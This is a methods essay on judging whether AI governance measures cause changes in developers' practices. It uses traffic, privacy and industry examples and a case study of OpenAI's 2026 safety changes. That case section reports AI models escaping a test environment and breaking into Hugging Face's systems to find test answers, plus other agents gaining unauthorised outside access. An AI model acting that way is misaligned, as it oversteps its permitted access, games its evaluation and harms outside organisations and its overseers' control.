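An earlier study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), had a more favourable result. It analysed 10,405 checklists that authors had submitted in 2020 and 2021 to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. For ten items, it could compare the answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist was introduced. Smith, Dodge and others had checked those 50 papers by hand for a previous study. Reporting was higher in the later papers for eight of the ten items.

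The study has only one reading from before the checklist, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from a trend already under way. The two readings were also collected differently, because authors described their own papers in the later one. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have provided code. Magnusson and colleagues apply a similar discount to their own data, which lowers the share of papers with code from about 46% to 33%. A gap of that size between claimed and confirmed code could produce an apparent rise even if authors had changed nothing.

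The answers barely changed over the year that the four conferences covered, which counts against a steady trend. If reporting had been rising on its own since 2018, one might expect it to have kept rising. A single jump followed by a plateau fits a checklist that had a one-time effect, but it also fits authors who overstated their reporting by the same amount each time.

Both studies concern research papers, not company training runs. Authors must fill in a checklist to submit a paper, and they can describe their hardware without changing the experiment.

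### Action taken after an unusually bad year

Governments often act when things are going badly, and this creates a bias that can be mistaken for success. In the classic example, 324 people died in traffic accidents in Connecticut in 1955, the most in any year of the decade so far. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, and he threatened not to reappoint judges who were too lenient. In 1956 there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives.

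*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) puts these two figures into a series from 1951 to 1959. The drop of 40 was less than half as large as the previous year's rise, and only slightly larger than the drops in several other years. The very high figure for 1955 plausibly caused the crackdown. If so, deaths would probably have fallen in 1956 anyway through *regression to the mean*, because extreme years are usually due partly to bad luck, which rarely repeats in full.

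For a series without a trend, the expected size of the effect depends on the long-run average *m* and the correlation *r* between one year and the next:

expected next value = *m* + *r* × (extreme value − *m*)

Suppose AI companies together average 20 serious security incidents a year, and the correlation between one year's count and the next is 0.25. After a year with 32 incidents, the expected number for the following year is 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 23. If a government passes a law after the bad year, it can expect to report nine fewer incidents even if the law does nothing.

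An interrupted time series can make this error worse. For example, there might be 20, 20, 20 and 32 incidents in the four years before a law, and 20 in each of the three years after it. Comparing the averages would suggest that the law prevented 3 incidents a year. But a trend line fitted to the first four years slopes upwards because of the bad final year. It projects an average of 35.6 incidents for the next three years, which raises the estimate to 15.6 prevented a year. Leaving out the year that triggered the law reduces the estimate to zero.

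Comparison with places that had an equally bad year but did nothing about it can also help. Rhode Island's death rate rose in 1955 by a similar amount to Connecticut's, and in 1956 it fell even further than Connecticut's without a crackdown. Campbell and Ross call this a striking argument against an effect. But over the next three years, deaths kept falling in Connecticut and rose in Rhode Island. Regression to the mean explains a single drop after an extreme year much better than it explains a gap that keeps widening. Campbell and Ross conclude that there was a sustained fall in deaths but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown caused it.

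Glass reanalysed the monthly figures in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, also from 1968. Connecticut's death rate fell by 0.408 per 100 million miles driven relative to four neighbouring states when the crackdown started, with a p-value of 0.065. But only 0.152 of that was a fall in Connecticut, and the other 0.256 was an average rise in the other states. The largest rise was in Massachusetts, which had made no comparable change. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Connecticut's rate would have risen too without the crackdown. Glass adds that none of the calculations correct for regression to the mean.

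The same bias arises when a regulator picks companies instead of years. If it investigates the five developers with the worst scores on some index, their average will probably improve by the next edition, since some of them scored badly by chance. The British regulator's list of ten large AI developers is less prone to this bias because the regulator seems to have chosen them more for their size than for poor scores.

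### When the effect does not start on the official date

The model requires a single date T, but companies can respond to a law before it applies. Suppose the share of developers using outside testers was growing by 4 points a year, from 20% to 24% and then 28%. It would have reached 32% in the fourth year, but developers preparing for a coming law raised it to 40%. In the three years after the law took effect, the share was 44%, 48% and 52%, each 8 points higher than it would have been without the law. A trend line fitted to the four earlier years is steeper because it includes the preparation, and it projects 44%, 50.4% and 56.8%. The estimated effect therefore averages −2.4 points, even though the law raised the share by 8 points.

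This problem is called *anticipation*. The simplest remedy is to leave out the period from when companies could see the law coming until it took effect. Fitting the line only to 20%, 24% and 28% gives the correct answer of 8 points. It isn't always obvious when companies could see a law coming, though, so it makes sense to try several starting points for that period. Leaving out years also leaves little data to fit when there are only four of them.

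According to Pineau and colleagues, the NeurIPS organisers tried an early version of the checklist on the final manuscripts of the 2018 papers, which were due in January 2019. Coakley and colleagues count 2018 as the last year before the checklist, but some of that year's papers may already have benefited from it. If so, the estimated slope before the checklist would be too steep and the estimated change in slope too small.

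Work that straddles the starting date raises a similar difficulty. *How to Disclose?* (2026) studies a rule that, from 29 August 2023, required creators on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to declare their use of AI. The study sorts projects by the month they ended because a typical project lasts more than a month, and some that launched before the rule may have been exposed to it later. But creators made the declaration when they submitted a project, so this approach probably counts some projects as exposed even though their creators never had to make one. With AI models the overlap can be much longer. A developer may have chosen its training data months before a law took effect and released the model months after. Sorting by release date would then count the model as trained under the law.

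Effects can also arrive late. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the timing of AI companies' privacy policy changes with that of product launches and regulatory actions. Policies tended to change around launches but often lagged well behind regulatory milestones, which the study attributes to legal checks and the time it takes to interpret guidance. A regulator's action against a single company can work faster, as when OpenAI extended its policy one month after Italy banned its service in March 2023. Training practices probably take longer to change than policy wording, so a study that covers only the first few months after a law could miss the law's effect.

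Allowing for a delay gives researchers more ways to find an effect by accident. They can combine a delay of six months, a year or 18 months with a jump, a change in slope or an effect that fades. If they run ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise deciding on the shape and timing of the expected effect before looking at the outcome. In their main example, a smoking ban in Italy, researchers expected an immediate drop in hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies because earlier evidence suggested that the short-term effects of smoke on the heart wear off quickly. Lung cancer would have been a poor choice of outcome because the delay is long and varies a lot.

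### Short series and placebo dates

The Italian data covered 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 admissions in each, which was enough to detect a fall of 11%. Data series on AI developers are usually much shorter. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, has had three editions.

The example of outside testers shows how little a short series can prove. Suppose the yearly figures typically miss the trend by 3 points, in either direction and independently of each other. The estimated effect of 6 points then has a standard error of 5.2 points:

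3 × √(1/4 + 3.5²/5 + 1/3) ≈ 5.2

A rough 95% range runs from −4 to 16 points, so the data are compatible with a harmful rule as well as a very effective one. The middle term under the root is the largest. It reflects uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the line extends beyond the four years used to fit it. Adding older data would help only if the trend was the same in those years, which is often not the case in AI.

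The calculation also assumes that each year's error is unrelated to the next year's, which is rarely true. A company that hires a large testing team one year will probably still have it the next, so its practice will stay above the trend in both years. Researchers call this similarity between neighbouring errors *autocorrelation*. It usually makes the data less informative than they look, so ordinary formulas give standard errors that are too small. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan invented state laws and tested their "effects" on women's wages in the US. With about 20 years of data, a common method found a statistically significant effect for up to 45% of these laws, when it should have done so for 5%.

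Statistical models can allow for autocorrelation, but the amount is hard to estimate. Glass's analysis of Connecticut uses 108 months of data and includes a parameter for how much of one month's random shock carries over into later months. Within the likely range for that parameter, the test statistic for a drop in deaths runs from −0.86, which is not significant, to −2.05, which just passes the usual significance threshold of 2 in absolute value.

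A researcher can also test the method by pretending that the rule began on some earlier date, when nothing happened, and running the same analysis. Repeating this for many *placebo dates* shows how large an "effect" the method tends to find when there is none. Glass made a similar comparison with other winters. Connecticut's death rate fell sharply between December 1955 and January 1956, right after the governor's announcement, but it fell between December and January in six of the eight winters on record, and the drop two years later was almost as large. The 1955–56 drop was therefore mostly an ordinary seasonal pattern, which Glass removed before estimating the effect.

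Bertrand and colleagues propose using the whole set of placebo estimates in place of a standard formula. If the real estimate is larger than 19 placebo estimates, it ranks first out of 20, for a p-value of 0.05. The method is simple and needs few assumptions about the errors, but placebo dates close together give overlapping results, so they add less information than the same number of widely spaced dates. Each placebo date also needs enough data on both sides to fit a line. Monthly records going back five years provide plenty of such dates, but four yearly figures before the rule provide hardly any.

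## Money, technology, incidents and other rules as rival causes

Projecting an earlier trend forward accounts for steady change, but not for other events around the time of the intervention. Some of these events are rival explanations, while others are steps through which the intervention works, and researchers have to treat the two in opposite ways.

A *confounder* influences both the intervention (or which developers it reaches) and the practice. A *mediator* is influenced by the intervention and in turn influences the practice. Funding can be either. Suppose a foundation pays for the campaign behind a safety standard and also pays the evaluators who test models under it. Funding is a confounder if the foundation would have paid the evaluators even if the campaign had failed, and a mediator if it started paying them only because the standard created work for them.

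| Role of funding | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Confounder | standard ← funding → testing |
| Mediator | standard → funding → testing |

In both cases the standard may also affect testing directly.

Suppose developers covered by a standard give outside evaluators 9 more days with each model than other developers do, and their evaluators have $10 million more to spend. When evaluators' budgets are equal, the gap between covered and other developers is 5 days. The remaining 4 days are therefore associated with the larger budgets, at 0.4 days of testing per extra million dollars.

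If the money came before the standard and for unrelated reasons, the standard's effect is 5 days, and the raw gap of 9 days includes 4 days that the money caused. If the standard attracted all of the money, its effect is the full 9 days, and comparing developers with equal budgets leaves out 4 of them. The figures are identical in the two cases, so a researcher has to find out when the money arrived and why. If $6 million was already there and the standard attracted the other $4 million, its effect is 5 + 4 × 0.4 = 6.6 days.

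Adjusting for a mediator, such as evaluators' funding, can create bias. Suppose evaluators get large budgets either because of the standard or because of a scandal, and scandals also make developers test more. Among developers with well-funded evaluators, those outside the standard will then mostly be ones that had a scandal. They test a lot for that reason, which makes the standard look less effective than it is. It is usually safest to adjust only for funding as it stood before anyone expected the standard.

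### Funding for evaluation

Public figures on this money are patchy and measure different things. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the EU unit enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers has 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies. The two outlets may be counting the same staff. Either way, the Act created the work these people do, so they are a mediator of its effect. A study that compared Europe only with places that had as many AI supervisors would remove much of enforcement's contribution from its estimate of that effect.

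Philanthropic grants are more likely to be confounders, since one foundation can pay for both advocacy and evaluation. To judge whether a grant is a confounder, a researcher needs its date, recipient and purpose, and the foundation's total giving to AI safety is of little help. A grant that an evaluator received two years before anyone drafted the standard may be a confounder, while a grant to carry out tests that the standard requires is probably a mediator. A grant made in the months just before adoption could be either, because the funder may have expected the standard to be adopted.

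Company spending raises a further problem because it can be part of the outcome. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a model rather than updating its weights). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored inference takes up a quarter of a company's computing, the monitoring adds 5% to the total. Whatever the right figure, this spending is a measure of the new practice itself, so adjusting for it would remove nearly all the effect of anything that had led OpenAI to monitor more.

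### What technical change does on its own

Developers increasingly train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Many of these models work as *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent needs the computer it works on to be isolated from other systems. Developers would therefore have started testing and containing agents even if no rule had required it.

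A change in the mix of training runs can make a practice appear to spread when no developer has changed its policy. Suppose developers have always monitored half of the training runs in which models use tools, and no other runs. If tool-use runs grow from 10% to 60% of all runs, the monitored share of all runs rises from 5% to 30%. A law passed in the meantime would seem to have increased monitoring sixfold. Counting only tool-use runs would show no change, because the monitored share is 50% both before and after the law.

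Technical advances are a confounder because they can prompt new rules as well as change company practice. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden security flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered reviewing models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. The federal testing centre CAISI signed evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If those three companies now test more for hacking ability, either the agreements or the advances that led the government to seek them could be the reason.

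Technology can also be a mediator. If a law requiring incident reports led developers to build agents that keep fuller records, those agents would be part of the law's effect.

### OpenAI's changes from July to November 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Over the next four months, OpenAI announced a series of changes to how it runs and reviews frontier training. Several possible causes of these changes occurred within the same few weeks.

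| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI files confidentially for a stock market listing | Investors |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts a security response after an internal service fails | Incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach | Incident |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish an open letter | Letter |
| 31 July | EU officials confirm talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | EU enquiry |
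| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | EU law |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that its Astra model may have critical hacking ability | Technical change |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause, stricter isolation and more monitoring | **Outcome** |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend its AI law | State law |
| 24 August | Alabama announces an investigation | State enquiry |
| 20 September | A model in training gets limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses again | Incident and **outcome** |
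| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety documentation | **Outcome** |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes safety reviews between three stages of a model's life | **Outcome** |

In its August statement, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, is closer to a proposal. It argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model must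 pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and frontier training takes place without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. These are all OpenAI's own descriptions, so the outcome here is what the company announced, which may differ from its actual practice.

In August, OpenAI gave three reasons: the breach, early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules, and rapid progress in its internal research. It named no law, letter or investor. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it was saying it had tightened its requirements in response to the breach. A company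 has reasons to present a change as its own responsible choice, so OpenAI's silence about regulators is only weak evidence that they played no part.

The timing is evidence that the breach was a cause of the changes. OpenAI says that immediately after the breach it stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The changes also fit what had gone wrong. Monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated the model.

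In the September incident, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. New restrictions on the same kind of activity followed both incidents, which is stronger evidence that incidents lead to such restrictions than a single case would be.

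Still, an incident does not always lead to a pause. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which was possible because someone had accidentally given them internet access. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's changes in August were therefore not yet a sector-wide shift.

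OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This earlier commitment is a rival cause, though the dates fit it imperfectly. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI's finding about Astra. Earlier signs may have prompted the pause, but the finding itself explains the extra monitoring of Astra better than it explains the pause.

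The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Pachocki signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter can't have caused the first restrictions, which predate it. It may have influenced later measures, or at least their wording, since OpenAI called its August measures "pacing". Staff could also exert pressure by leaving. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause.

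Lawmakers had set the start date for EU enforcement long before the breach, so that date, at least, was not a reaction to it. From 2 August the Commission could demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The rules cover AI acting outside human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI had restricted its research clusters before that date, but it could have been preparing for enforcement, and the underlying duties had already applied for a year.

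The EU's talks with the two companies are different because they were about the hacking incidents, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the talks led OpenAI to tighten its controls, they mediated the breach's effect. But for someone estimating the effect of the talks, the breach is a confounder.

In May, before the breach, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It also said that its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements. The framework suggests that these rules affected what OpenAI published, but it is weaker evidence that they affected training.

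*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SB 53 was in force during the breach but that the breach triggered none of its disclosure rules. Three days after announcing its changes, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training and to require developers to monitor them. If California agrees, anyone who later compares practice before and after the amendment could credit it with monitoring that OpenAI already had in place.

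State attorneys general may have had more influence than the statute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI about this type of safety decision. Alabama's investigation came too late to explain the August announcement, but The Week (2026) reports that a coalition of 14 states had written to OpenAI earlier that month. Federal officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. That delay applied to release rather than training, but a company loses less by pausing if it expects its next release to be delayed anyway.

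Investor scrutiny could have encouraged or discouraged OpenAI's pause. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and The Week suggests that the breach could complicate the listing, which would give the company a reason to show that it was in control. But OpenAI says the new safeguards brought great cost and delays. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and called this streamlining before the listing. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. Anthropic was also expected to list its shares and did not pause, so a planned listing is not enough to explain OpenAI's pause.

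The breach and Astra's capabilities are the best-supported causes of the August changes. The November document is harder to attribute, because by then every candidate cause had had months to take effect. The breach will also complicate later studies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites it as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. If such a standard follows, the breach will be a cause of both the standard and the changes its sponsors credit to it.

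### How strong would an overlooked cause have to be?

No list of rival causes is complete. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the *E-value* in 2017 to show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The calculation starts from the *risk ratio*, RR, which is the share of exposed developers that adopt a practice divided by the share of others that do. Exposed here means that the intervention reaches them. If 60% of exposed developers and 30% of the others adopt the practice, RR is 2:

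**E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4**

A confounder could account for the whole gap in adoption if it were 3.4 times as common among exposed developers as among the others and also made adoption 3.4 times as likely. Suppose every exposed developer has had a serious incident, compared with 29% of the others. Developers that have had an incident adopt the practice 60% of the time, and the rest adopt it 17.6% of the time, whether or not the rule applies to them. The exposed group then adopts at 60% and the other group at about 30%, even though the rule has no effect.

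A confounder with a weaker link to exposure can produce the same risk ratio if it has a stronger effect on adoption, and vice versa. If it is *a* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed and makes adoption *b* times as likely, the largest risk ratio it can produce alone is *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* equal to *b* and solving for their shared value gives the formula for the E-value. When *a* is 6, *b* needs to be only 2.5 to produce a risk ratio of 2.

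With few companies, an E-value of 3.4 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each group has ten developers, and six in the exposed group and three in the other adopt the practice. If the rule had no effect and nine of the 20 were going to adopt anyway, six or more of them would fall in the exposed group by chance about 18% of the time. A rough 95% range for the risk ratio is 0.7 to 5.9. Because that range includes 1, the E-value for its lower end is 1, meaning that chance could explain the data without any confounder. The estimate is also sensitive to individual companies' decisions. If one exposed company had decided against the practice and one of the others had adopted it, the risk ratio would be 1.25 and the E-value about 1.8.

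The E-value also depends on whether one counts the developers that adopt the practice or those that do not. In the same example, 70% of the unexposed developers and 40% of the exposed ones do not adopt it. The ratio of those percentages is 1.75, which gives an E-value of 2.9 instead of 3.4.

A ratio of 3.4 is not large for a confounder in this industry. California's main duties apply only to developers with high revenue, which are also more likely to have large safety teams. If eight of the ten developers subject to these duties have such a team and two of ten others do, the ratio is 4. The teams could then explain the whole gap in adoption if they made adoption 3.5 times as likely.

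## Comparing developers the intervention reached with those it did not

Some rival causes, such as a widely reported breach, affect every developer at once. Developers outside an intervention's reach can show roughly how much practice would have changed anyway. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change among the developers the intervention reached and subtracts the change among the others:

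**effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)**

Suppose three developers sign a pledge to give outside evaluators more time with new models, and three others do not. The signers' average rises from 10 days to 19, and the others' from 6 to 11. The signers gained 9 days and the others 5, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 4 days. The estimate would have been 9 days from the signers alone, and 8 from comparing the two groups only after the pledge.

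The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the signers would also have gained 5 days without the pledge. The two groups can start at different levels but must be changing at the same pace. Nobody can check this for the period after the pledge, though earlier figures help. If the signers had already gained 3 days more than the others over an earlier period of the same length, only 1 of the 4 days could be attributed to the pledge. The method also can't remove the effect of an event that affects one group more than the other, such as a scandal at one of the signers.

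### Trackers on European websites

Privacy law offers much better data for this method than AI governance does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) counted the trackers on 294 websites each month from May 2017 to December 2019. A tracker is software, usually from another company, that collects data about a site's visitors. The study classified a website as European if it had an EU address or most of its visitors were in the EU.

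| Average trackers per website | Before GDPR | After GDPR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European websites | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other websites | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |
| Difference | 7.3 | 3.4 | −3.9 |

Tracking increased on European websites after the law, but it increased more elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison of European sites alone would suggest that the law had backfired. Comparing them with sites elsewhere gives an estimated reduction of about 4 trackers per website (95% range 0.8 to 7.1), or 15% of the 26.7 that European sites would otherwise have had.

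With many websites and months, researchers usually get the same estimate from a regression:

**Y<sub>it</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>t</sub> + β·E<sub>it</sub> + error**

Y<sub>it</sub> is the number of trackers on website *i* in month *t*. a<sub>i</sub> is the website's own baseline level, and d<sub>t</sub> accounts for whatever affected all websites in that month. E<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the law applied to the website at the time and 0 otherwise, and β is the estimated effect of the law.

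The size of the effect depends on what "the same pace" means. The table's estimate is based on European websites adding the same number of trackers as the others. But the other websites more than doubled their trackers, and the same growth rate would have taken European sites from 16.6 to 34.7, in which case the law prevented 12 trackers instead of 4. When two groups start from different levels and both are growing, their trends can't be parallel in both absolute and percentage terms. Miller and colleagues found that the groups had moved roughly in parallel before the law, but they also ran the analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gave an estimated cut of about 39%.

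The estimate also depends on the choice of websites. When Miller and colleagues used a larger sample of 29,735 sites, including those without data for every month, the estimated reduction was only about 1 tracker. All versions of their analysis point to a reduction, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### A weighted comparison group

Sometimes no single unexposed developer, and no simple average of several, had a trend similar to the exposed developer's. A *synthetic control* can then serve as the comparison. It is a weighted average of unexposed developers that tracks the exposed one as closely as possible before the intervention. Usually, no weight can be negative and the weights add up to 1. In the invented example below, a rule applies only to developer X, from year 4, and the figures are days of outside testing.

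| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Developer A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Developer B | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 |
| 75% A + 25% B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The mixture matches X exactly for three years and then reaches 16 days, so the estimated effect is 4 days. Difference-in-differences with equal weights on A and B would have given 2 days, because B was growing much faster than X.

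Schmitt, Miller and Skiera (2021), in *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior*, used synthetic controls to study the GDPR's effect on visits to 6,286 websites. For each website and group of users that the law covered, they chose five from the same industry that it did not cover and whose past visits had followed the most similar pattern, then calculated a weight for each of the five. They estimate that the law reduced visits by about 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months. They limited the number of comparison websites because, in a large pool, some weighted combination will match past visits by chance and then diverge.

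This danger is serious for AI developers because there are so few years to match. With three yearly figures and five comparison companies, many mixtures may fit the past perfectly yet give different predictions for later years. Leading developers are also hard to match. A weighted average can't exceed its highest component, so if the exposed developer tests more than all the others, no mixture will reproduce its record.

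### When participants join at different times

Interventions often reach companies in stages, which researchers call *staggered entry*. Companies that join later can serve as the comparison group until they join. They may also be a better match than companies that never join, because they were willing to take part.

A developer that has already joined is a poor comparison, because the effect on it may still be growing. Suppose a standard adds 3 days of testing in a developer's first year and 3 more in its second, and nothing else changes. Developer A joins in year 1 and developer B in year 2. Between those two years, both gain 3 days, so comparing B with A would give an effect of zero, although the standard caused both increases. The regression above makes such comparisons automatically when entry is staggered. Comparing each new entrant only with developers that have not yet joined avoids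 this problem.

Hospitals in England show how useful the waiting group can be. Matching Michigan was a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. It copied a programme in the US state of Michigan that had reported reductions of up to 66% within 18 months. Intensive care units joined in four groups, one after another. Bion and colleagues (2013) report in *Matching Michigan* that infections in adult units fell by 60% over 20 months, from 3.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups.

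But hospitals that had not yet enrolled were improving too, and the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care also fell in parallel, even though the programme addressed care inside those units. Bion and colleagues concluded that the drop was probably part of a wider improvement in English hospitals. The methods may still have worked. Staff in the waiting units may have heard about the Michigan results and started using the same methods early, in which case the comparison shows only that formal enrolment added little.

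### Who signed the White House commitments

Companies signed the White House commitments in stages too. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The second group signed too soon after the first to be a useful comparison, and nobody scored the companies' practices at the time.

The main study of these eight commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The 16 signatories averaged 53.3%, ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

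The average score for securing model weights was only 17%. One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the average could not have been above 20.8%, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.

These scores measure how far companies' published behaviour matches what they promised. They don't measure the effect of the promise, because there is no score from before it. An average of 53.3% could be a large improvement on early 2023 or no improvement at all. Wang and colleagues searched for actions going back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did six months before signing.

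Companies would probably have earned some of the points without any pledge. All 16 reported what their models can do, which helps sell them. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking and related measures, in many cases because they made no audio or image models. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. If that consortium changed how companies share information, at least part of the credit belongs to a different intervention.

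Vague promises make it even easier to comply without changing anything. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that paid outsiders to find flaws, as promised. But the programmes excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. The first group had been bound by the commitments for only two months longer, and both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring, so the extra time probably does not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the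 same day but scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that the type of company matters more than the date of signing.

Companies that already do most of what a pledge requires have the least to change, so they are the most likely to sign it (*self-selection*). The gap between signers and non-signers therefore combines the pledge's effect with the gap that would have existed anyway.

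A better study would score documents from the first half of 2023 and from the end of 2024 with the same indicators. It would also include developers that never signed, such as AI21 Labs. If the signers' scores had risen from 35% to 53% and the others' from 20% to 33%, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. Even this would not fully solve the problem. A company may sign because it already plans to improve. Its earlier scores would not show those plans, so its later improvement would look like an effect of the pledge.

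### Signatories of the EU code

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a similar comparison. Eight companies that had signed all or part of the EU's code of practice averaged 45.0 points, and five that had not averaged 33.8. Wan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the code, because the code came out midway through their work and the EU could not yet impose penalties. They think the code may have influenced what companies disclosed. For example, Google's safety framework had begun to mention harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code.

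The gap also depends heavily on individual companies. Excluding IBM, a signatory that scored 95, shrinks it to about 4 points. xAI signed only part of the code, and counting it as a non-signatory widens the gap to about 19 points.

Unlike the White House study, the index has earlier scores, so a difference-in-differences is possible for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The average score of the seven signatories fell from 51.9 to 49.4, while that of the two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Meta, fell from 67.5 to 48.5. The estimated effect of the code is therefore 16.6 points, although the code came out too late to have had much influence. Most of this estimate comes from Meta's 29-point fall, because the comparison group has only two companies. The index's new indicators may also have suited some companies better than others.

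### The 33/50 programme

A voluntary programme on toxic chemicals shows what researchers can do with better data. In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to reduce their releases of 17 chemicals. According to the EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, it aimed to cut total national releases of these chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and companies surpassed the final goal. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that by March 1994 the agency had invited more than 8,000 companies and nearly 1,200 had joined.

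Companies had to report their releases to a public register whether or not they joined the programme. Researchers therefore have yearly figures for participants and non-participants, including some from before it began, but they have not agreed on how much of the fall in releases was due to the programme. No comparable record exists for AI pledges.

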